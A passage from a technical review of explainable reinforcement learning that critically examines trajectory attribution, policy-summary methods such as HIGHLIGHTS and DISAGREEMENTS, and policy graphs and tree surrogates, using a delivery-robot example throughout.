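A typical past run need not have influenced the policy. To find runs that did, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, ask which training data would have to be missing for the agent to act differently. They study *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. Retraining without every possible set of runs would take far too long, so they remove one cluster at a time:

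1. A network that models sequences encodes each run. The average of its outputs is the run's embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings and chooses the number of clusters.
3. The method adds up all the embeddings and rescales the result to get one *data embedding* for the full dataset. It does the same for each version of the dataset with one cluster missing.
4. It trains a new policy on each reduced dataset, with the same algorithm, settings and initial weights as the original.
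5. It compares the actions of the new policies with the original action in the state that needs explaining, and picks the cluster to blame.

The last step uses two distances. The method first finds the policies whose actions differ most from the original action. Among these, it picks the one whose data changed least:

$$K = \arg\max_j\; d\big(\pi(s), \pi_j(s)\big), \qquad c^* = \arg\min_{j \in K} W(\bar d, \bar d_j)$$

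Here $\pi_j$ is the policy trained without cluster $j$, and $\bar d$ and $\bar d_j$ are the data embeddings of the full and reduced datasets. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must shift to become another. The aim is to find the smallest change in the data that changes the decision.

In a small grid world with goals and lava, the method attributed a rightward move to three runs, including some far from the agent's square. Distant runs can influence the move because reinforcement learning passes value backwards from rewards to earlier states. A run that reaches the goal from a distant square can raise the value of every route leading to that square.

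The two-distance rule can also pick the wrong cluster. Suppose the robot's data includes a large cluster of falls on icy trips down SHORT and a small cluster of safe icy trips along LONG. Removing either one makes the new policy take SHORT on ice, so the two new actions differ equally from LONG. The method then attributes the decision to the cluster whose removal changes the data less, probably the small one. The explanation would cite the safe detours and leave out the falls. Also, if two clusters both taught the robot to avoid SHORT, removing only one might change nothing.

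The Seaquest results suggest that this problem is serious. Policies retrained without one of the eight clusters disagreed with the original in 90% to 94% of states. Nearly every cluster was therefore a candidate for nearly every attribution, and data distance mostly determined which one was chosen. The two clusters with the smallest data distances received 31% and 26% of the attributions, while the three with the largest received 3% to 5% each. Disagreement this widespread could also come from unstable training. Retraining on the full dataset from different initial weights and counting how many actions change would help check this.

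Deshmukh and colleagues trained a second Seaquest agent with a different algorithm, found similar attributions, and concluded that the method is reliable. But the data distances don't depend on the training algorithm, so the attributions would be similar anyway. The paper's tables also give disagreement rates for the two algorithms that are identical to four decimal places, which is hard to explain unless someone copied the figures.

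### Which claims held up

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues repeated the work in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study* (2024). They had partial code for the grid world and had to rebuild the other experiments themselves. They tested four claims:

| Claim | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|
| Training on fewer runs lowers the expected return from the starting state | Partly held |
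| Runs in the same cluster show similar behaviour | Partly held |
| Distant runs can influence a decision | Partly held |
| People correctly identify the runs behind a decision | Not supported |

The original paper's figures cast doubt on the first claim. Its text says that the original policy's expected return matches or exceeds that of every policy trained on reduced data. This is true in the grid world, but in Seaquest the original policy scored 86.0, while the policies trained without clusters 5 and 7 scored 87.3 and 89.2. Some reduced policies also scored higher in Breakout and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. These results show that more data was not always better, but they don't show that the attributions are wrong, because removing data can help if it contains bad play.

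The evidence for the fourth claim came from ten people who already understood the grid world. On average, they chose the run the method had cited as the best explanation 70% of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the other 30% as people failing to identify the real influences. They assume the method's answers were correct, but the study was too small and indirect to establish that. In another task, participants rated one of the cited runs about as relevant as a random one.

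### Runs that mix several behaviours

Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long run usually contains several behaviours. One robot trip, for example, may include leaving the depot, crossing a square, choosing LONG and waiting at a door. Citing the whole trip as the source of a decision doesn't show which part mattered. The objection applies most clearly to the grid world, because Deshmukh and colleagues had already cut the Seaquest runs into 30-step pieces and the HalfCheetah runs into 25-step pieces. But fixed-length pieces can still split one behaviour or combine two.

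Rishav and colleagues therefore divide runs by behaviour first. A network reads a sequence of states and actions and replaces each step's internal representation with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes. It learns the codes by using them to predict later states. The method then builds a graph of the codes, intended to have strong connections between codes that often follow each other or have similar representations, and cuts it where the connections are weak. Each resulting group of codes is a behaviour. The printed formula makes connections stronger as the distance between two codes increases, which would favour dissimilar codes, so it may contain a sign error.

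To explain an action, the method trains a small imitation model on each behaviour's segments and asks which model would act most like the policy in the current state. For continuous actions, it picks the behaviour with the smallest average squared error:

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - \hat a_{k,i})^2$$

where $a_i$ is one of the action's $n$ components, such as the force at one joint, and $\hat a_{k,i}$ is the prediction of behaviour $k$'s model. For discrete actions, it compares the action probabilities instead.

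The method found between 10 and 12 behaviours in each of three environments. Some had clear descriptions, such as crossing lava or refilling oxygen, but several were varieties of exploration, and the researchers couldn't say what one of them represented. They also adjusted the graph's settings to get groups that people could interpret, so the clear descriptions partly result from that choice. The paper reports that the attributions are highly accurate, but it supports this mainly with examples and has no independent record of the correct attributions.

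Dividing the runs makes the explanations more specific but weakens the causal claim. Deshmukh and colleagues remove data and check whether the decision changes. Rishav and colleagues look for a behaviour that would produce a similar action, which doesn't show that the policy learned the action from that behaviour. At the icy fork, models of "avoiding ice" and "avoiding crowds" might both choose LONG. The imitation models may also have to predict actions in states unlike any in their own segments. A combined method could divide the runs by behaviour, remove one behaviour at a time and retrain, though it would still need to separate the effect of the missing data from that of unstable training.

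### Agents with several objectives

*TREX* applies the retraining approach to agents that balance several objectives. The user gives each objective a weight, such as 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for saving energy, and the agent adapts its behaviour. The method records 25 runs of the trained agent for each set of weights, cuts them into segments of 20 steps and clusters the segments. It then trains one policy to imitate the agent from all the segments, and others from data with one cluster missing. For each objective $i$, it measures the relative loss

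$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i_{\text{all}} - R^i_{-c}}{R^i_{\text{all}}}$$

where $R^i_{\text{all}}$ is the return of the policy trained on all segments and $R^i_{-c}$ is the return without cluster $c$. A cluster matters most to the trade-off if removing it improves one objective and harms the other.

In a two-objective version of HalfCheetah with equal weights, removing a cluster of segments that showed small, slow hops raised the return for speed by 34% and lowered the return for energy saving by 15%. This makes sense because the hops save energy but reduce speed. (One passage in the paper's discussion reports this result backwards.) Removing a cluster of longer, faster strides had the opposite effect.

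Other results are harder to trust because the imitation policy is a surrogate for the agent. In a swimming task with a weight of 0.25 on speed, the trained agent had a speed return of 51, and the policy trained on all the segments had 70. This 36% gap is larger than the effect of removing any single cluster, which was at most 28%. The attributions may therefore describe the surrogate better than the agent.

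The segments also come from the trained agent rather than its training history, so *TREX* can explain an agent whose training data is lost. However, it only shows which behaviours a copy must be trained on to achieve similar returns, not which experience taught the original agent to hop.

All of these attributions assume a fixed dataset. Deshmukh and colleagues leave agents that gather their own experience to future work, because each run also affects which runs come next. If the robot had never fallen on SHORT last winter, it would have kept driving there and recorded different trips. Those trips are missing from the data, so deleting the falls and retraining on the remaining recordings can't show how the robot's training would have gone without the falls.

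## Summarising a policy by selected states and clips

Someone deciding whether to put the delivery robot on public streets needs to know how it generally behaves but has no time to watch every recorded trip. A *policy summary* is a small set of states or short clips that shows this general behaviour. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) defines the task as choosing $k$ clips, each $l$ consecutive states long, from an agent's recorded runs. The limit $k$ reflects how much a person can watch and remember. Ideally, the clips let the viewer predict what the agent will do in states they leave out.

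Researchers select clips mainly by importance or by reconstructability. Selecting by importance favours states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's reward, while selecting by reconstructability favours states that best help a person work out the rest of the policy. These criteria often conflict. Nearly every competent driver brakes for a child in the road, so a clip of a self-driving car doing so is important but reveals little about that car's policy. A choice between two safe routes is less important, but it may show how the car balances speed and caution.

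### Choosing the moments that matter most

HIGHLIGHTS selects by importance. It scores each state by the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and builds the summary as it goes:

1. At each step, it computes the importance of the current state.
2. If the summary holds fewer than $k$ clips, it adds the state. If the summary is full, the state must beat the least important one already there, which it then replaces.
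3. It saves the steps just before and after the state, so that the viewer can see the context.
4. It then skips a fixed number of steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.

Amir and Amir ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man per agent, kept five clips of 40 states each and skipped 50 steps after each addition to the summary. Because of this skipping, the algorithm never considers a crucial state that comes just after a mildly important one it has added.

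Suppose the robot's summary has room for two clips. On dry days the robot takes SHORT, which narrows to a ledge beside the pit. Driving straight along the ledge is worth 9 and steering into the pit is worth −10, so a ledge state scores 19. The icy fork scores 6 − 4 = 2. A cell in an empty corridor, where going straight is worth 5.9 and swerving 5.6, scores 0.3. The robot crosses the ledge on every dry trip, so both clips show the ledge, and the viewer never learns that the robot avoids this route on ice.

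HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant by the same researchers, is meant to prevent such repetition. It finds the state in the summary that most resembles the new one and compares the new state's importance with that state only. If the summary already holds the icy fork and one ledge state, the algorithm compares the next ledge state with the first ledge state. The new state is no more important, so the summary keeps the fork, which the basic algorithm would have replaced.

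This protection depends on the order of events. If two ledge states fill the summary first, the fork needs a score above 19 to be included, and it never is. The rule also needs a measure of distance between states. If that measure gave the ice reading little weight, the icy fork and a dry one might count as near-duplicates.

### Whether highlights help people judge an agent

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The agents were trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the better agent. The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with clips from the start of play.

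The odds of choosing correctly were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12.09 times as high as with the opening clips. An odds ratio of 2.38 would raise a success rate of 60% to about 78%. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. The opening clips were worst for comparing the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest comparison. Participants' comments suggest that the strongest agent looked reckless because it took risks early in the game.

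A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the two weaker agents, the hardest pair to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with the diverse summaries as with the basic ones. Many participants mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent. In the other two comparisons, results for the two versions did not differ significantly.

These are good results for choosing between agents, but the participants never had to predict an action. Someone can correctly conclude that one Pac-Man agent plays better without knowing which way it will turn at the next junction. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since people in the second experiment did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

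### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, select states in a similar way but give the viewer a different job. The viewer compares the states in which the policy strongly prefers certain actions with the states in which a person would. A state is *critical* if the best action is much better than acting at random:

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}^\pi(s) > t$$

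Here $\bar{Q}^\pi(s)$ is the unweighted average of the Q-values in state $s$, and $t$ is a threshold. If no Q-values are available, a state can count as critical when the policy's action probabilities have low *entropy*, meaning that the policy nearly always picks from a few actions. This second definition doesn't work for an agent that always takes its best action, because its entropy is zero everywhere and every state would look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a bonus for acting randomly, so that the agents would learn to favour particular actions only where the choice affects the return. Even then, they found the Q-values more reliable, because an agent can earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment.

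To avoid near-duplicates, they recorded 10,000 time steps, took the 10% most critical states, grouped these into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. This avoids the order problem in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV because the clustering happens after all the states have been recorded. However, the icy fork would still have to be in the top 10%, and a robot that crosses the ledge often enough could fill the top 10% with ledge states.

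The choice of formula can reverse the ranking. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, use a version of HIGHLIGHTS that subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. Suppose the robot can also brake on the ledge, which is worth 8.5:

| State | Q-values | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus mean | Highest minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ledge | 9, 8.5, −10 | 19 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
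| Icy fork | 6, 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Corridor | 5.9, 5.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

Two formulas rank the ledge first, but the third ranks the fork first because the robot has only one good option there and two on the ledge. Amir and Amir acknowledge that subtracting the lowest value may make little sense when there are many actions, since no reasonable agent would consider the worst one.

Huang and colleagues first checked how people react to flaws in a set of critical states. They showed 72 people either a win rate or a hand-made set of states from Pong containing at most one error. Trust fell sharply when the policy took a wrong action in a critical state, but not significantly when the set omitted a critical state or included a harmless one. The omission is arguably the more dangerous flaw, but it is hard to spot because viewers have to notice that a state is missing. A summary limited to ten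 states may also omit a critical state only because it ranked below the top ten.

In the main study, 60 people judged two driving policies, one that crashed about once every 700 time steps and one that crashed about once every 640. The second policy failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. Participants saw ten critical states, ten random ones or a one-minute recording of each policy. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy. They also trusted it less, but that difference was not significant.

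This group was also less inclined than the others to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as increased trust. With the worse policy, this reluctance could equally be dangerous, because the test included two situations that the policy couldn't handle.

### Choosing clips from which a viewer can infer the rest

Choosing examples from which a viewer can reconstruct the policy requires a model of how the viewer generalises. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, assume that people infer what a robot is trying to maximise and use this to predict its behaviour. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and is usually done by a machine observing people rather than, as here, by a person observing a machine.

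The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars, and the viewer doesn't know the weights $\theta$. After watching the robot's best trajectories $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ in $n$ situations, the viewer's belief is

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

The method adds one situation at a time, choosing whichever most increases the viewer's belief in the true weights. The viewer learns almost nothing from watching a car change lanes on an empty road, because a cautious car and an aggressive one would do the same. If the car cuts in front of another, the viewer can rule out most of the weights that would make it cautious.

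The delivery robot shows how this differs from importance. Suppose SHORT saves two minutes, a fall is as bad as $w$ minutes of delay, and the risk of falling on SHORT is 40% on ice and 5% on dry ground. A clip of the robot taking LONG on ice implies that $0.4w > 2$, so $w$ is above 5. A clip of it taking SHORT on a dry day implies that $0.05w < 2$, so $w$ is below 40. A viewer of both clips could predict that the robot will take LONG in snow with a 50% risk of falling, but couldn't predict its choice on a wet day with a 10% risk. A second ledge clip would add nothing to the first, so this method would pick the fork despite its low importance.

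A perfectly logical viewer would discard every $\theta$ for which an observed trajectory wasn't the best possible. People can't judge this exactly, so Huang and colleagues also modelled approximate viewers. Some find a $\theta$ less likely the further its best trajectory is from the one they saw, and others discard it only when the two are far apart. Distance was measured by reward, by position on the road or by general strategy, such as merging in front of a car or behind it. In a user study, clips chosen for one of the approximate viewers helped people predict the car's behaviour significantly better than clips chosen for the perfectly logical viewer. Clips chosen for the other approximate viewers did not, so the benefit depended on how the viewer's imprecision was modelled.

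The best results came from also requiring the clips to cover every strategy. If the car sometimes cuts in and sometimes brakes to merge behind, the viewer needs to see both.

### When the viewer reasons differently

People may not think about rewards. They might recall the most similar clip and expect the same action, which is closer to *imitation learning*, where a program copies actions without modelling any goal. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) built one summary method for each kind of viewer and tested what happens when the method assumes the wrong kind (*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*).

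For viewers who infer rewards, each clip restricts the possible reward weights $w$:

$$w^\top\big(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,a')}\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a'$$

Here $\mu^{(s,a)}$ is the expected discounted total of each reward feature when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The condition requires the action shown to be at least as good as the alternatives, a restriction of the same kind as the two limits on the penalty for a fall. The method picks clips until they cover all the restrictions implied by the full policy, or until the budget runs out.

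For viewers who imitate, the method links similar states in a graph and predicts an unseen state's action from its neighbours. It repeatedly adds to the summary the state that would remove the most prediction errors in other states. An imitating viewer who has seen the robot in one icy clip would expect LONG on every icy day and be wrong when the battery is nearly empty. The method could fix this with another clip, but if such states are few, it will first choose clips that correct more errors.

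Lage and colleagues asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in nine unseen states, after viewing a summary of either type. One task was a simulation of HIV treatment, with the medical names disguised. The other was a grid of coloured tiles with different rewards. They also gave the same nine states to programs that imitate or infer rewards:

| Task | Summary designed for | Imitating program | Reward-inferring program | People |
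|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | reward inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Coloured grid | imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Coloured grid | reward inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

The programs did far worse with the wrong summary, though the researchers had picked summaries and test states that produced this difference. People did worse with the wrong summary only in the HIV task, where 78% described something like imitation and only one person described inferring a goal. Random guessing would have scored 25% in that task, so people who saw the reward-based summary barely learned anything.

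In the grid, 27% of people described reasoning about rewards and 15% described imitating. The other answers were too vague to classify. Whichever summary they saw, people who mentioned rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who mentioned imitation. So how a person reasoned mattered more here than which clips they watched. Some people also used features that the agent ignored, such as distance from the centre of the screen, and neither method accounts for that.

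### Showing where two policies differ

Summarising two agents separately may not help much in choosing between them. Suppose an updated robot takes SHORT on ice when its battery is nearly empty, but the old version never does. Both cross the ledge safely on dry days, so HIGHLIGHTS could produce almost identical clips for them. Among 29 works on policy summaries, Saulières found only two that compare policies. One, by Amitai and Amir, presents the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm, which searches directly for states where two agents choose different actions.

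One agent, the *leader*, controls the simulation. At every step, the algorithm checks which action the other agent, the *disagreer*, would take. If the two agents' actions differ, it lets the disagreer act alone for a few steps, records where it ends up, returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. It then repeats this with the roles reversed, since each agent leads the simulation into different situations. Viewers see both agents' paths on the same screen.

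Many disagreements are trivial, such as passing a car on the left or the right. The algorithm therefore ranks them by how much the two paths' final states differ in value:

$$\mathrm{Im} = \big|V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\big|$$

Here $s^{L}_{+h}$ and $s^{D}_{+h}$ are the states that the leader and disagreer reach after $h$ steps. $V$ is the sum of both agents' valuations, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 because their Q-values may be on different scales. If the paths rejoin, the score is 0.

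Because the score adds the two agents' valuations, it can miss disagreements about which outcomes are good. Suppose one robot values speed and the other safety. After the fork, the fast robot rates the end of SHORT at 0.9 and the end of LONG at 0.3, while the safe robot's ratings are the reverse. Both sums are 1.2, so the score is 0, even though a buyer would want to see this disagreement. The measure works best when the agents agree about which outcomes are good but differ in how well they achieve them.

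The user studies fit this pattern. In the first, 74 people compared three agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. The agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs of agents, people identified the better player significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS than with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries.

In the second, 45 people judged which of two highway drivers showed more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance. The drivers had different goals, so neither was simply better. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of drivers but not for the other, and people had no clear preference between the methods. Much of its advantage in the first pair came from a HIGHLIGHTS summary in which one driver happened to appear only in the bottom lane. Another set of clips might not have had this coincidence, so the result is weak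 evidence of a general benefit.

### Summaries in words and summaries of teams

Viewers of clips have to find the pattern in an agent's behaviour themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find it. A program first turns the agent's observations and actions into text, such as descriptions of nearby objects and "move forward". GPT-4 Turbo then summarises the agent's general behaviour from the text of 50 episodes. To avoid summaries that were too vague or too specific, the researchers generated ten per agent, measured how close each was in meaning to the average of all ten, and used the fifth closest.

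Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. With half marks for partial matches, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students endorsed 82% of the points in the generated summaries. One point they all rejected was that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". A record of an agent's movements can't show what it attends to.

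In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred a language model's written summary to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. But when people had to match a summary to the right agent, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats for any of the three agents, though for one agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident. Some participants praised the text for explaining why the agent made odd turns. The language model had no access to the policy network, so any such explanation was an interpretation. A newer model would probably describe the behaviour better, but a log of actions alone would still give it no evidence about the cause.

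Summaries are harder still to produce when several agents act independently and each sees only its own surroundings. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) summarise one run of a team as a diagram of completed tasks. The diagram lists the agents that completed each task and uses arrows to show which tasks had to come first. If two robots clear different streets and then lift a barrier together, the diagram has an arrow from each street to the barrier but none between the streets, because neither robot's record shows which street was cleared first.

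In a search-and-rescue game with nine agents and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes, compared with 534 for a baseline that drew a separate graph for each agent. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because each diagram covers one run and the baseline covers 100. Those 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so no single diagram was typical of the team. Boggess and colleagues prove that a diagram correctly and completely represents the run it came from, but their proof doesn't extend to other runs.

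In their study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. They saw the three most common plans as tables and lists of rules, so the clearer layout may explain part of the gain. A related method answers written questions, such as when two agents will do a task, by listing conditions that must hold and others that may need to. It helped 21 people predict behaviour better than a baseline did. But in a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the answers were ones that may need to hold, which would be little use to an operator.

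### Wrong values and missing states

Importance scores depend on the agent's Q-values, which are least reliable where a summary is most needed. Suppose the robot has rarely driven SHORT on ice and wrongly values it at 5.8 instead of 4. The fork's importance drops from 2 to 0.2, below that of the empty corridor. The summary then omits the fork because the robot hasn't learned that it is dangerous. The lowest Q-value in a state is especially unreliable, since a trained agent hardly ever takes its worst action and the estimate may date from early exploration.

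Amir and Amir recognise that weak agents may fail to identify states that people would consider important. Their participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best-trained agent. Inaccurate Q-values are one possible reason, though the weaker agents also had fewer skills to show. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help only if the agents don't all make the same mistake. In the critical-states approach, viewers are at least asked to look for important states that the agent has missed, but the Pong results suggest that such omissions don't concern people much.

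Better values wouldn't help with states that never come up in the simulation. If ice with a full battery occurs on one trip in 200, the chance of seeing it in 50 simulated trips is about 22%. Diversity rules choose among recorded states, so they can't supply a missing one. DISAGREEMENTS widens the range of states slightly by letting each agent lead, but it would still miss a situation that neither agent reaches. The written summaries have the same limit, which is harder to notice in a sentence such as "the robot always avoids ice" than in a set of clips. An auditor would have to place the robot in rare states deliberately, as in the guided runs of Frost and colleagues.

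### Viewers who generalise too far

Accurate clips of well-chosen states can still mislead viewers. In the Frogger study, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries described the best agent as indecisive. Amitai and Amir trace this impression to a single clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs. Selecting by importance makes such errors more likely because it favours dramatic moments and ignores how often they happen. Someone who sees the robot skirt a pit twice may conclude that it tends to take risks, even if it spends nearly all its time in corridors. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, but their summaries did not do so.

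Another option is to test viewers and correct their mistakes. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) borrows a method from mathematics teaching, in which pupils explain what is wrong with an incorrect solution. In the delivery example, a learner might see the robot taking SHORT on ice with a well-charged battery, explain why the real robot wouldn't do that and draw the correct route. Narayan used errors common among participants in an earlier study. In the new study, 39 participants learned the policies of two simulated robots by correcting errors, predicting routes and explaining their answers, or predicting routes alone.

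The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, either on the immediate test or on the one a day or so later, or in how much they felt they had learned. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests while the third got worse. This difference was not significant, though Narayan interprets it as a sign of better retention. Only 30 people took the second test, including 8 of the 13 who had explained their own predictions.

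The written explanations may be more useful than the test scores. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs and only 2 mainly copied earlier examples. This is nearly the opposite of what Lage and colleagues found in the HIV task. Narayan takes this as support for summaries that assume viewers infer rewards. However, the lessons were designed to teach trade-offs between costs, such as a longer route against a muddy one, so they may have encouraged this reasoning.

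## Summarising a policy by graphs, trees and rules

A graph, decision tree or list of rules describes the delivery robot's general behaviour directly, including in states that no clip shows. A tester can therefore compare the summary with the policy state by state.

### Grouping states into a graph

An *abstract state* is a group of states that the policy handles alike. A *policy graph* has one node for each abstract state, with arrows that give the agent's action and the probability of moving to another node. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a record of transitions (state, action, next state), the policy's state values, and the policy itself, which must always take the same action in a given state. State features must be yes-or-no, so the robot's battery reading might become "nearly empty", which is either true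 or false.

1. The method discards every transition in which the current policy would act differently, since it dates from earlier in training.
2. It sorts the rest into one group per action.
3. Within each group, it scores each feature by how much the state value varies with it.
4. It splits the group with the highest score in two, according to that feature, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until no score exceeds a threshold.
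5. The probability of moving from one group to another is the share of the first group's transitions that end in the second.

The score of feature $f$ in group $c$ is

$$I_f(c) = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of such states in the group. The method ignores the sign. Topin and Veloso use state values because states with similar values probably lead to similar futures.

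Suppose the robot takes SHORT on ice when its battery is nearly empty, and someone has recorded 1,000 trips. It took LONG on 500 of them, all icy. It took SHORT on 490 dry trips and 10 icy ones, and fell into the pit on 4 of those 10. If each route counts as one step, the graph starts at the depot, with an arrow of probability 0.5 to each of two nodes, LONG and SHORT. The LONG node has a single arrow, to "delivered". The SHORT node has an arrow of probability 0.992 to "delivered" and one of probability 0.008 to "in the pit".

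The graph therefore shows a 0.8% risk of falling after SHORT, although the risk is 40% on ice and zero on dry ground. If SHORT is worth 8 on dry ground and 4 on ice, the ice feature scores only $4\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.02} = 0.56$ in the SHORT group. Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions, which is 2 at this fork on ordinary days, so the method does not split the group. At a threshold of 0.5, it would split the group and show the higher risk on ice. Because the score depends on how common a difference is, the method can leave rare dangerous states grouped with many safe ones.

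Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented factory task in which making one item may use up others. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 possible states. A graph built from a record covering a tenth of them identified which features mattered in a given state with over 93% accuracy. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, even in a version with over a billion states. Predictions several steps ahead were always right when the task involved no chance. When it did, they gradually got worse the further ahead they went, partly because the graph predicts the next node from the current one alone.

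### Making the groups readable

These nodes have no names, and McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) object in *CAPS* that people can interpret such a graph only by its shape. In their method, the user supplies simple descriptions, such as "there is a stop sign", and CAPS combines the ones that fit each group of states into a short label. It forms the groups by training a decision tree to separate up to 500 recorded time steps from artificial data spread evenly over the same space. Cutting the tree at different heights gives larger or smaller graphs. By default, CAPS picks the height that best balances accurate values, predictable actions within each node and a small number of nodes.

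In a user study, people who saw CAPS graphs identified the agent's state and next action correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. Much of this gap probably comes from the labels, which the other graphs lacked. The labels also depend on what the user thinks to describe. If nobody supplies "the battery is nearly empty", the labels can't include the robot's exception. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) later added counterfactuals to CAPS. Saulières describes another approach, which uses hand-written yes-or-no descriptions to define the nodes themselves.

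*ASAP* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023) groups states using attention maps, which weight the features of a state, and learns the maps and groups together. One representative state can then stand for a group, with the map showing which of its readings matter. If that state were an icy morning with nearly all the weight on the ice reading, a viewer would know to ignore that morning's battery charge, which an ordinary prototype can't show. Bekkemoen and Langseth report that they could use the maps to hide features without affecting the policy's performance. This is good evidence that the agent could do without those features, though the agent might have taken different actions to earn the same reward. The method assumes a small number of features that people can already interpret.

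Merging too many states can also hide differences in meaning. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) studied policies with memory that had been converted into *finite-state machines*, graphs whose nodes record the contents of the network's memory. Researchers usually then merge nodes until the machine is as small as possible. Danesh and colleagues found that this can combine nodes with different meanings, so they start from the full machine and make only reductions that preserve the policy's key decision points.

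### Phases in a running robot

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, built a graph for a policy that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They recorded 5,000 time steps, mapped the states onto a plane and tried dividing them into between 2 and 20 groups. They chose ten groups because that number made the next group most predictable from the current one.

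The groups look like phases of a stride, such as landing on the front leg and pulling in the back leg. Nine of them each led to one particular next phase more than 70% of the time. The exception was phase 5, in which the robot rises into the air. Of its 546 time steps, 276 led straight back to phase 0, the start of the stride, and 244 led to phase 6, the start of an extra landing and jump.

Yasui and colleagues then fitted a simple model to the policy's actions in each phase, which adds up a separate contribution from each reading. These models reproduced 61% to 90% of the variation in the actions. The body's tilting speed contributed much more to the actions before the move to phase 6 than before the return to phase 0. They conclude that the policy switches its behaviour based on this speed.

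This conclusion goes further than the evidence. They didn't change the tilting speed to see whether the robot took the other branch, and the body's momentum might have determined the branch before the policy reacted. They also say that the policy "internally" acquired the phases, but they grouped states of the body and never examined the network's activations. A running body tends to repeat its positions whatever controls it, so the phases may not correspond to anything inside the network, though they are a useful way to divide up the behaviour.

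### Training a tree to imitate the policy

LIME fits a surrogate around a single state, but a surrogate for the whole policy has to work wherever the agent goes. A simple way to build one is to record the network in action and train a decision tree to predict its choices. But if the tree mistakenly steers the robot slightly too close to the edge of the ledge, the robot reaches a state that the network never visited. The training data contains no example of how to steer back, so another mistake is likely.

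*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports that in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, lists of rules trained on the network's own flights nearly always crashed the spacecraft. They scored between −467 and −240, compared with 221 for the network, even though the more detailed lists agreed better with the network on the states it visited.

An algorithm called DAgger reduces this drift by letting the surrogate act and then labelling the states it reaches with the network's choices. With this change, the most detailed rule list scored 155. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, build on DAgger in their algorithm VIPER:

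1. VIPER runs the network, records the states it visits and labels each with the network's action.
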